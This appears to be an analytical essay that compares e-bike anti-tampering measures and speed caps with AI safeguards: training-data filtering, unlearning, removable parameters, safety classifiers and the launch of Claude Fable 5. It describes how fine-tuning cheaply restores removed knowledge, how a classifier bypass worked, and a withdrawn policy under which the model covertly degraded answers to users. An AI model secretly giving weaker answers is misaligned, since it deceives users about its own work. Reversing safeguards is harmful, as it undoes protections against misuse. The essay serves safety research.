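Members of ZIV signed a voluntary commitment in 2016 to make tampering harder and warn customers about it. The industry then helped add requirements for detecting and preventing tampering to the 2017 version of EN 15194, the European e-bike standard. In 2021 the European industry confederation CONEBI launched its own initiative, "Companies against Tampering". A 2023 technical specification sets out repeatable tests so that different laboratories can check a bike's protection in the same way.

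Bosch, a major maker of e-bike motors, has had software that recognises tampering since 2018 or 2019. Claus Fleischer, who ran its e-bike business, described the 2020 version in an interview for Frieß (2021), *Illegal tuning of pedelecs and e-bikes*. If the software detects tampering during a ride, it puts the bike into an emergency mode. The rider can restore normal operation by riding in that mode for 90 minutes without the tuning kit. After the third restoration, only a dealer can restore normal operation.

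The increasing penalty gives the rider a reason to remove the kit and limits the harm from a single false detection. If the software wrongly detected a kit, the owner would lose 90 minutes of normal riding but would not need a repair. Repeated errors would be more serious.

Fleischer called the contest with kit makers a "game of cat and mouse", like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Bosch studies the kits on the market and updates its software, and the kit makers respond with new workarounds, which they can sell to thousands of riders who could not have devised them. Altered open-weight AI models spread in a similar way.

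It is unclear whether efforts to stop tampering are working. In 2025, nine years after the first pledge, ZIV said a large number of kits were still on sale and in use. It gave no estimate of how many riders the technical measures had stopped. The Czech figure of 10% is a snapshot, so it can't show whether tampering has risen or fallen.

Evidence on mopeds was also scarce. The EU adopted anti-tampering rules for two- and three-wheeled motor vehicles in 1997 and required the European Commission to study whether they were appropriate. For that study, Dittmar, Melz and colleagues (2003), in *Anti Tampering Devices relating to Two or Three Wheeled Motor Vehicles*, sent questions to manufacturers, approval authorities, inspection services and police. Few replied, and those they reached said they had no statistically useful data on the key questions.

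Another approach is to stop the sale of tuning kits. France has banned selling and advertising them. In Germany, when Frieß wrote in 2021, sellers only had to warn customers not to use the kits on public roads, and ZIV was still asking for a ban in 2025. A ban is a structural approach in Cheng's sense, but it works less well against sellers abroad who post kits directly to customers.

Dutch law forbids selling kits without approval. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* (2026), the April letter setting out the government's plan for fatbikes, says that a business also breaks the law if it supplies a kit and fits it. The ministry is studying businesses that fit kits without supplying them, which the current ban may not cover. It has also aimed a publicity campaign at parents, because research by the youth organisation TeamAlert found that teenagers with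 involved parents were less likely to modify their fatbikes. This finding is also a correlation, and involved parents may have more cautious children.

### Checking e-bikes before sale

Dutch e-bikes may currently use the road unless they turn out to break the rules. On 4 December 2026, Hart van Nederland's *Karremans onderzoekt kentekenplicht voor alle elektrische fietsen* reported that Karremans was studying a rule that would require manufacturers to get approval before selling any e-bike and every e-bike to have a number plate. This would apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to bicycles, since a bike that nobody had checked would stay off the road. A milder option would require approval only for parts such as the drive, battery and brakes.

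Approval before sale would help with bikes that are illegal when new, as many seem to be in California. It would do less to stop owners from modifying approved bikes later, though number plates would make those owners easier to trace. Plates would also burden every law-abiding owner. Germany alone had more than 11 million e-bikes at the end of 2023, so requiring plates there would mean issuing millions of them to people who have never modified their bikes.

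Checks on sellers are limited. Karremans explained that the Dutch product safety authority has to cover many kinds of goods and that it acts on e-bikes mainly when there are signs of a battery fire risk. An advert rarely proves that a bike is illegal, and the authorities can't enforce an order in court against a seller with no legal entity in the EU. In one case, Dutch prosecutors seized many fatbikes, then released them and dropped the case after the companies guaranteed that their assembly process would keep the motors within 250 watts.

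The Dutch government also plans a separate category for fatbikes, with a minimum age of 14. Dagblad010's *Karremans werkt nog met politie aan handhaving fatbikes* (2026) reports that a bike will count as a fatbike if it meets two of three criteria, based on tyre width, weight and saddle. Experts have warned that manufacturers could quickly design new models to avoid the definition. Karremans replied that a fatbike with a narrow tyre and an adjustable saddle is just an e-bike, "and that's fine". His answer works if the concern is children riding two to a bike, but the redesign wouldn't slow a modified motor.

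California changed its e-bike definitions in a 2024 law, SB 1271, which took effect in January 2025. The law allows Class 1 and Class 3 bikes a walking mode of up to 3.7 mph without pedalling and requires certified batteries from 2026. More changes may follow, as Schrader (2026), in *Lawmakers in Sacramento Move To Regulate E-Bikes*, counted at least nine e-bike bills in the state that year.

Campaigners object to some of these bills because they could burden legal e-bikes. Streets For All, a Los Angeles group, wants the state to concentrate on "e-motos", illegal machines that can reach 50 mph, and to use existing laws against the companies that make and sell them. That seems sensible where most of the fast machines are illegal from the start. But the group also says Agrawal and Fang's report makes the case that e-motos are the main cause of rising injuries, and the report doesn't go that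 far. Agrawal and Fang say that data on incidents by class of machine are "virtually non-existent", and that police and hospitals often record illegal machines as electric bicycles.

Agrawal and Fang's proposals include requiring sellers to tell buyers which class a machine belongs to and defining the 750-watt limit as peak power. They also suggest replacing the three classes with two, so that low-power e-bikes would follow bicycle rules and high-power ones would follow moped rules.

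### How fast people ride, and who gets hurt

Most riders don't seem to need a faster motor. In *The German Naturalistic Cycling Study*, Schleinitz, Petzoldt and colleagues (2017) fitted speed sensors and cameras to the bikes of 90 people in and around Chemnitz in 2012 and recorded four weeks of each person's ordinary riding. They analysed 85 complete sets of data, covering 16,873 km. The speeds below are averages in km/h and exclude time spent standing still.

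| Age of rider | Bicycle | Pedelec | S-pedelec |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 or under | 16.6 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| 41 to 64 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 25.1 |
| 65 or over | 13.9 | 14.8 | – |
| All | 15.3 | 17.4 | 24.5 |

Overall, pedelec riders were only about 2 km/h faster than cyclists. Those over 65 averaged about 10 km/h below the 25 km/h cap, so removing it would have made little difference to most of them. Riders aged 40 or under came much closer to the cap, which fits the Czech finding that younger people are more likely to modify their bikes. One of them averaged 31 km/h, almost as fast as the fastest S-pedelec rider. That person was either exceptionally strong or had a motor that didn't stop at the cap.

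On a 10 km commute, the average S-pedelec rider would save ten minutes over the average pedelec rider. The faster motor itself probably saves less, because the study had only nine S-pedelec riders, all men and none over 64.

A modified bike can be much faster than these averages. DEKRA's *Why tuning up a pedelec can have devastating consequences* (2024) reports that one of the company's accident analysts examined more than 120 modified pedelecs, whose top speeds averaged 39 km/h. These bikes may have been faster than most modified bikes, since an accident analyst is more likely to see a bike after something has gone wrong. At 39 km/h, a bike and its rider have 2.4 times as much kinetic energy as at 25 km/h, and the brakes have to turn all of it into heat to stop the bike.

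DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, braked a pedelec ten times in a row, from 25 km/h in its original condition and from 39 km/h after modification. The brakes got much hotter at the higher speed. Overheated discs slowed the bike less and gripped unevenly. Because the brakes weaken gradually, the rider may not notice until they fail. Extra speed and vibration can also crack the frame, handlebars or seat post.

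The financial risk can be severe as well. Roland Huhn, a legal expert at the German cyclists' association ADFC, told Frieß that a modified pedelec has no motor insurance and that the owner's personal liability policy won't pay either. The owner's liability is unlimited, and the rider risks up to a year in prison for riding without insurance. An injured pedestrian could also go without full compensation, because a 17-year-old rider is unlikely to be able to pay for a lifetime of care.

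The cap may also do some harm. On a street where cars travel at 50 km/h, drivers pass a pedelec going 25 km/h with a speed difference of 25 km/h. If the bike could do 39 km/h, the difference would be only 11 km/h. Smaller differences matter here because Agrawal and Fang found that motor vehicles were involved in most e-bike deaths. On a cycle path, however, a higher speed widens the gap between riders. A pedelec at 25 km/h is about 10 km/h faster than the average cyclist in the German study, but at 39 km/h it would be 24 km/h faster.

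### Slowing e-bikes only in some places

A speed limit could vary by street if the safest speed does. Some Dutch cities already restrict fatbikes by place. Enschede has banned them from its centre during shopping hours, and Amsterdam decided to ban them from the Vondelpark from 11 May 2026. These rules are context-dependent, but the bike does not apply them automatically. An officer has to see the rider and decide whether the bike is a fatbike.

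An e-bike could instead reduce its own assistance, as intelligent speed assistance (ISA) does in some cars. Schrapel, Graf and colleagues (2024) mention in *When the E-bike Takes Over* that Amsterdam was considering a 20 km/h limit for e-bikes. They built a bike that let an experimenter change the assistance limit from a phone during a ride. In a pilot study in Karlsruhe, 15 people rode it around a park with the limit set to 16, 19 or 22 km/h. They covered about 300 metres at each setting, with the motor on either low or high power.

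With the display removed, the riders could hold an unknown speed fairly accurately by feeling when the motor stopped helping, and they did it better on high power. On average they thought they were going slower than they were, which suggests that riders need to see their speed if they are expected to keep to a limit.

The pilot shows that the technique can work for cooperative riders. The participants were 23 to 40 years old and were told to ride at the highest speed the motor supported. A teenager in a hurry could keep pedalling above the limit, because the bike reduced its assistance without applying the brakes. An experimenter chose each limit, so the study didn't test whether a bike could detect which street it was on.

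That lookup would be difficult in a city. Satellite positions can be off by several metres between tall buildings, and a cycle path may be only two or three metres from the road. If the lookup placed a bike on a slow path when it was on the road, the bike would lose assistance among faster cars, while the opposite error would leave it at full speed among pedestrians. If the bike couldn't find its position, the fixed 25 km/h cap could still apply, so it would be no faster than a pedelec is today.

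Rental scooter operators in many cities already use geofencing to lower a scooter's top speed in mapped slow zones. A scooter has no pedals, so its rider can't make up for the lost power. An abrupt drop in speed at the boundary can unbalance the rider, who is standing, or surprise a cyclist close behind. Lowering the speed over several seconds would reduce that risk, but the scooter would have to start slowing before the boundary to avoid entering the zone too fast.

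Rental companies have an advantage over governments because they own the vehicles and can change the limits on all of them. This could cover a lot of riding, since Americans made 59 million trips on about 76,000 shared e-bikes in 2024, according to Agrawal and Fang. Privately owned bikes are harder to limit, because an owner who has already modified a bike to escape a 25 km/h limit is unlikely to leave a 16 km/h limit in place.

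## Can a dangerous capability be left out of an AI model?

Researchers have built language models that lack most of a hazardous type of knowledge and still do about as well on unrelated subjects. But these models are small by current standards, and someone with the weights, the right data and about $100 of computing could probably put the knowledge back.

Such a model is like an e-bike with a weak motor, whereas most AI safeguards are like a software cap on a strong one.

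### Why trained refusal is not a cap

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. It learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text that includes virology papers as well as recipes. Developers later train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes how it responds but leaves the knowledge in its weights.

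*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Some users get around refusals by wording a request carefully, and anyone with the weights can cheaply fine-tune the model to stop refusing. If the model never had the knowledge, rewording the request won't produce it.

Developers can try to leave a dangerous capability out of a model in three ways. They can filter the relevant text out of the training data. They can train the model on that text but confine what it learns from it to parameters that they later delete. Or they can try to remove the knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning.

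### Unlearning

Unlearning is convenient because it doesn't require training a new model, but its effects are easy to reverse. A widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), uses extra training to change the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The training pushes these numbers in a random direction when the text is about the hazardous subject and keeps them roughly the same for other text. The rest of the model then gets little useful information about the hazardous subject, so the model answers questions on it badly.

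Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried RMU on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is relevant to bioweapons but harmless in itself. RMU reduced the model's score from 83.2% to 44.1%; guessing would score 25%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out the life-science material, and its score rose to 78.3%.

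A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own documents could therefore accidentally undo the safeguard. Jin and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but other groups have also found unlearning easy to reverse. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes slowing relearning by pushing parts of the network into a range where further training has little effect on them.

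### Filtering the training data

The best-known test of filtering comes from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data.

Their filter had two stages. A simple program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous-biology vocabulary. About 92% of the pretraining documents needed no further checks. A classifier, trained on examples that experts and other AI models had labelled, could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

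The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining data. A milder version used the classifier only for the last part of training, where it reduced removals from 9.4% of documents to 5.0%.

The researchers also used WMDP-Bio, but found that a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also wrote a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no clear loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area.

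The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

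The team also tried training models on false biology, on the theory that correcting errors in a model would be even harder than adding missing knowledge. This didn't work, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

### When the user supplies the information

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it didn't learn in training if that information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A model that can search the web could find such text itself.

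Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two safeguards complement each other. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool could also search without it, so the model may not add much. This is less reassuring if the model can explain a paper the user wouldn't understand without help. For a hosted model, the ability to use information it wasn't trained on can even be useful, because the provider could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted user needs it.

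### Filtering words instead of documents

A mostly harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences, and deleting the whole document also removes the harmless text. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They used a classifier to mark medical passages in the training data and replaced the words in those passages with a placeholder.

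The researchers trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead of individual tokens had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology.

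A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered one, and it rarely refused other questions. Their document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a kind of unlearning during pretraining. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 normal training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With about one billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model on medical papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

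That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The extra step also made the model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering depends on good labels, and labelling billions of documents accurately is expensive. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous text, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. A looser filter would keep more harmless text but let more hazardous text through.

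Shilov and colleagues propose selective gradient masking, which tolerates labelling mistakes better. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Before training, they reserved a small part of each layer for biology: one of its 32 attention heads, which relate words to each other, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units, which do much of the remaining processing. They then handled each article according to its label.

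| Label | Parameters used to predict the text | Parameters that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Not biology | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| None | All | All |

The biology articles could therefore add knowledge only to the reserved parameters. Training on the articles labelled as not biology taught the rest of the model to work without those parameters. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, which removed most of the model's knowledge of biology.

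Under filtering, if the classifier misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. With selective gradient masking, the reserved parameters have already begun to specialise in biology by the time the model trains on a missed article, so they respond to it most strongly and absorb most of the information in it.

To measure how much gets into the rest of the model, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left some Spanish text unlabelled and calculated:

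**Leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in training**

With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens in its training data, the model was as proficient in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Leakage was therefore about 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition under filtering. It fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

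On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than either a filter that dropped only biology articles or a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It preserved more of those related subjects than the stricter filter did. However, it slowed the learning of everything else by an amount equivalent to wasting 5% or 6% of the training compute.

### One training run, several models

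A provider might want to offer virology knowledge to vaccine researchers but not to the public. With filtering, that requires training two models, and each further combination of subjects requires another. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get all the combinations from one training run (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026).

GRAM adds a small module for each dual-use subject, such as virology, to every layer of the model. General text trains the shared core, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the core learns to work with or without it. Virology text always trains the virology module and sometimes trains the core as well. Training the core on virology text more often improves the model's knowledge of virology but makes that knowledge harder to separate. To take virology out, the provider switches off its module.

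Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They compared five separately filtered models with five versions of their own model, one with no modules and four with one module each. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on both the subjects it kept and those it removed, and it used a fifth of the training compute. The four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and switching them all on did not make the model worse at virology.

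An established alternative, LoRA, trains small add-ons for a finished model. A single add-on did about as well as GRAM, but the results got worse when the researchers combined several. They also tried an unlearning method, but fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

GRAM's advantage over filtering and LoRA was clearest when only half the training data had labels. On the removed subjects, the GRAM model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute, compared with 85% for filtering and LoRA. Even so, the GRAM model still had some knowledge of virology.

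The team also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at each size, and both methods removed subjects more effectively as the models grew. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because the researchers trained only one model of each type at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model had an unusual result on virology that they attribute to its settings. They also tested relearning with only about half a million tokens, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used.

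GRAM combines a built-in cap with a context-dependent restriction. When the virology module is off, the model lacks that knowledge, however the user words a request. But the provider switches modules on or off depending on who the user is, which requires a context lookup. If the lookup returns no result, the provider can leave the module off and still offer everything else. Failing closed this way is much milder than what Anthropic did in June 2026, when it disabled two models for every customer. If the provider instead deletes the module and publishes the weights, the restriction becomes an ordinary built-in cap.

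### Adding removable parts to a finished model

Selective gradient masking and GRAM require a developer to train a new model. Jin and colleagues tried to get a similar result with existing models. They used three open-weight mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. They added eight experts to each layer, trained the model to route hazardous material to them, and then deleted the added experts.

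On Qwen3.5, this reduced the WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 32.4%. Deleting the experts lowered the score to 62.9%, less than half of the total drop, and a round of RMU afterwards produced the rest.

The researchers then compared two ways of fine-tuning the model. When they kept the extra experts during fine-tuning and deleted them afterward, the score rose only to 42.8%. When they deleted the experts first, it rose to 63.0%. A developer can fine-tune the model before deleting the experts, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them, so 63.0% may be a better guide to what happens after release. The fine-tuning data was again ordinary text without life-science material, so a deliberate attempt to restore the biology knowledge might raise the score further.

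### How hard is it to put the knowledge back?

Researchers agree that filtering lasts longer than unlearning and similar methods applied after pretraining, but their estimates of the difference vary widely.

| Study | Largest model tested | How much more fine-tuning filtering withstood |
|---|---:|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | More than 10 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 6.5 to 7 times |
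| Rathi and Radford, removing documents | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford, removing tokens | 1.8 billion | 13 times |

The absolute amounts vary even more. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up on medical papers after 0.1 million tokens, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood attacks with up to 300 million. The studies removed different subjects, and *Deep Ignorance* measured recovery with test questions, whereas the others measured how well the model predicted text. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, well before it can pass a medical exam.

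Even 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is inexpensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. They add two caveats: the estimate assumes a suitable dataset is available, and some people lack the skills to fine-tune a model.

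O'Brien and colleagues also expect data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless proxy. But only one group has to collect it, because others could then reuse it.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but performed almost the same on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for $47 to $79, even in the largest model. Filtering therefore offers little protection against a capable attacker when, as here, the missing data is in a public database.

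Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, the retroviruses. The filter barely changed how well the model predicted the effects of mutations in the family that includes influenza.

### What else goes with the knowledge?

A cap that removes more than the dangerous knowledge makes the model less useful to legitimate users. In Jin and colleagues' biology experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of a broad academic exam but accounted for 57–75% of the fall in the models' scores. One model, Intern-S2, scored 68.2% on those subjects after the full procedure, compared with 85.8% after unlearning alone. Unlearning alone did less harm to neighbouring subjects but was easier to reverse.

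In the comparison between caps and context-dependent restrictions, *q* is the share of legitimate uses that need the missing capability. If a developer removes only details of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, *q* may be tiny. If the removal also makes the model worse at ordinary physiology, *q* is larger because it also counts uses by nursing students.

Some capabilities may be impossible to remove cleanly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific facts, which come from a small share of training documents, but less well for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) instead tries to confine unwanted behaviour to parameters that can be removed. When a detector finds an example of that behaviour during training, the example updates only those parameters.

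Hacking is harder to classify because it depends on both specialist facts and general programming skill. A model that can find bugs to fix them can probably also find bugs to exploit them. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate the two by any method.

Jin and colleagues reduced Qwen3.5's score on a cybersecurity test from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to chance. But the test is multiple-choice, so it measures only what the model knows about hacking. None of these studies tested whether a model could break into a computer. Removing cybersecurity from another model, Gemma 4, also cut its score on school-level maths problems from 71.4% to 53.6%. Further training brought the score back to 69.9%, so the damage may have been temporary. The other two models lost only about three points.

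### From small models to frontier ones

The largest model any of these groups trained from scratch had 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, while Qwen3.5 starts at 83.2%. A frontier model has more knowledge to remove and is better at inferring what was left out of its training data.

Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering has a larger effect in larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a handful supplied by the user. They think filtering would still help, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, which would give safety classifiers more to detect.

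Developers already filter the training data of models that people rely on, but they disclose little about it. Rathi and Radford say most frontier labs do some basic filtering. Anthropic has described using a classifier to find and remove material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

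Filtering also has to happen before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do. If a developer discovers a new hazard after pretraining, it has to retrain the model or use a less durable method. If it hosts the model, it can add a safety classifier in the meantime. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded will keep whatever the filter missed, even if the developer corrects the next version.

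## How well do runtime restrictions separate harmful from legitimate requests?

Safety classifiers can tell clearly dangerous requests from everyday ones fairly well, but they often block harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Both were true of Claude Fable 5. In the model's first two months, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, hid one restriction from users and apologised for it, and closed a minor bypass in a way that interrupted ordinary programmers. It then let most everyday biology questions through.

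### From written rules to a blocked request

A developer first writes rules for what the classifier should block and allow, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such rules to generate large numbers of artificial requests and answers, and trained the classifiers on them. If a rule is too broad, the developer can rewrite it, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

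In service, the classifier gives each exchange a score *s* for how dangerous it looks, and the provider chooses a threshold *t*:

**Block if s ≥ t**

Suppose a student's question about how viruses enter cells scores 0.3, and a request for help making a virus more contagious scores 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 blocks only the second. But someone might disguise a dangerous request so that it also scores 0.3, so a cautious provider might set the threshold at 0.2 and block the student too. Anthropic deliberately blocks a range of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin.

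The margin also limits the damage from a bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that someone who gets only slightly past the classifier gets answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems | Block for now |
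| Low-risk dual-use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some errors |

Security professionals routinely do penetration testing. Anthropic says the tester's identity and authorization distinguish it from a crime. The text of a request rarely proves either, so the classifier blocks professionals as well as criminals.

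When a classifier blocks a request, the provider can refuse to answer or fall back to a less capable model.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to the older model because it thought a narrower classifier might miss dangerous requests and perfecting it would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

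Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test.

The 5% figure is an average over all users, so it could be accurate even if the classifier interrupted biologists in nearly every session. Outside testers got very different rates depending on what they asked, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

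| Tester or test | Type of task | Refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---:|
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of useful work | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | about 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

The fallback to Opus 4.8 recovered much of the value lost to refusals. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and at 56% when each refusal counted as a failure, so Opus 4.8 correctly answered more than a third of all the questions. But customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they switch the fallback on.

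Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and reduce false positives. This affects even users whom the classifiers never interrupt. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored the test's private questions.

### A restriction that users couldn't see

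Fable 5 also had a safeguard against requests for help developing advanced AI models. According to its system card, a safety document, the model would give weaker answers to such requests without telling the user. The methods could include altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, according to the original wording quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

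AI researchers objected to the policy within hours, Goldman reported in Fortune (*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that it would make the model less helpful to people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but thought its safeguards in general were "a little too trigger-happy".

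Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) recorded the revision on 11 June, two days after the launch. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting AI development work altogether.

Hiding a restriction has a security benefit, because an attacker who sees a block knows the attempt failed and can keep changing the request until one succeeds. The provider may then need a wider safety margin, which blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

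A hidden restriction might also waste an attacker's time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) suggests that plausible but wrong answers can deter misuse better than refusals, because a refusal prompts a determined person to look elsewhere.

A deliberately wrong answer harms an innocent user more than a refusal does. A hospital engineer who gets deliberately poor code might spend a week looking for their own mistake, while a user who sees a refusal can at least try another model. Hidden false positives are also harder to correct, because the people they affect don't know to complain.

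Even people whom the safeguard never affected had a reason to doubt the model's answers. That was a serious drawback for a restriction that covered 0.03% of traffic, and Anthropic was right to withdraw it.

### A minor bypass and its repair

Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The researchers' report led to the US government order that made Anthropic suspend the model on 12 June.

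Anthropic judged this a minor bypass. It found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

It has since drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for bypasses. The score depends on how much a bypass adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily attackers can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can discover it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass Amazon reported would presumably score 0 or close to it.

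Anthropic has an interest in a low score, but other companies could check its claim by giving their own models the same task. Anthropic also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and considered both extraordinarily strong.

By the time the government lifted its order on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

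An informal test suggests that this effect on legitimate requests was substantial. According to the blog rentierdigital.xyz, a project called BridgeMind reran its coding tests the day after Fable 5 returned. Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, mainly because the system sent nine of the 12 debugging tasks to Opus 4.8 and the testers scored those as zero. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often programmers in general would have requests rerouted, and a real user would have received an answer from Opus 4.8.

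If the bypass gave attackers nothing new, blocking it prevented little harm and interrupted a lot of ordinary work. That seems like a poor tradeoff on safety grounds alone, though it may have been necessary to persuade the government to let the model return.

### What Fable 5 refused in July

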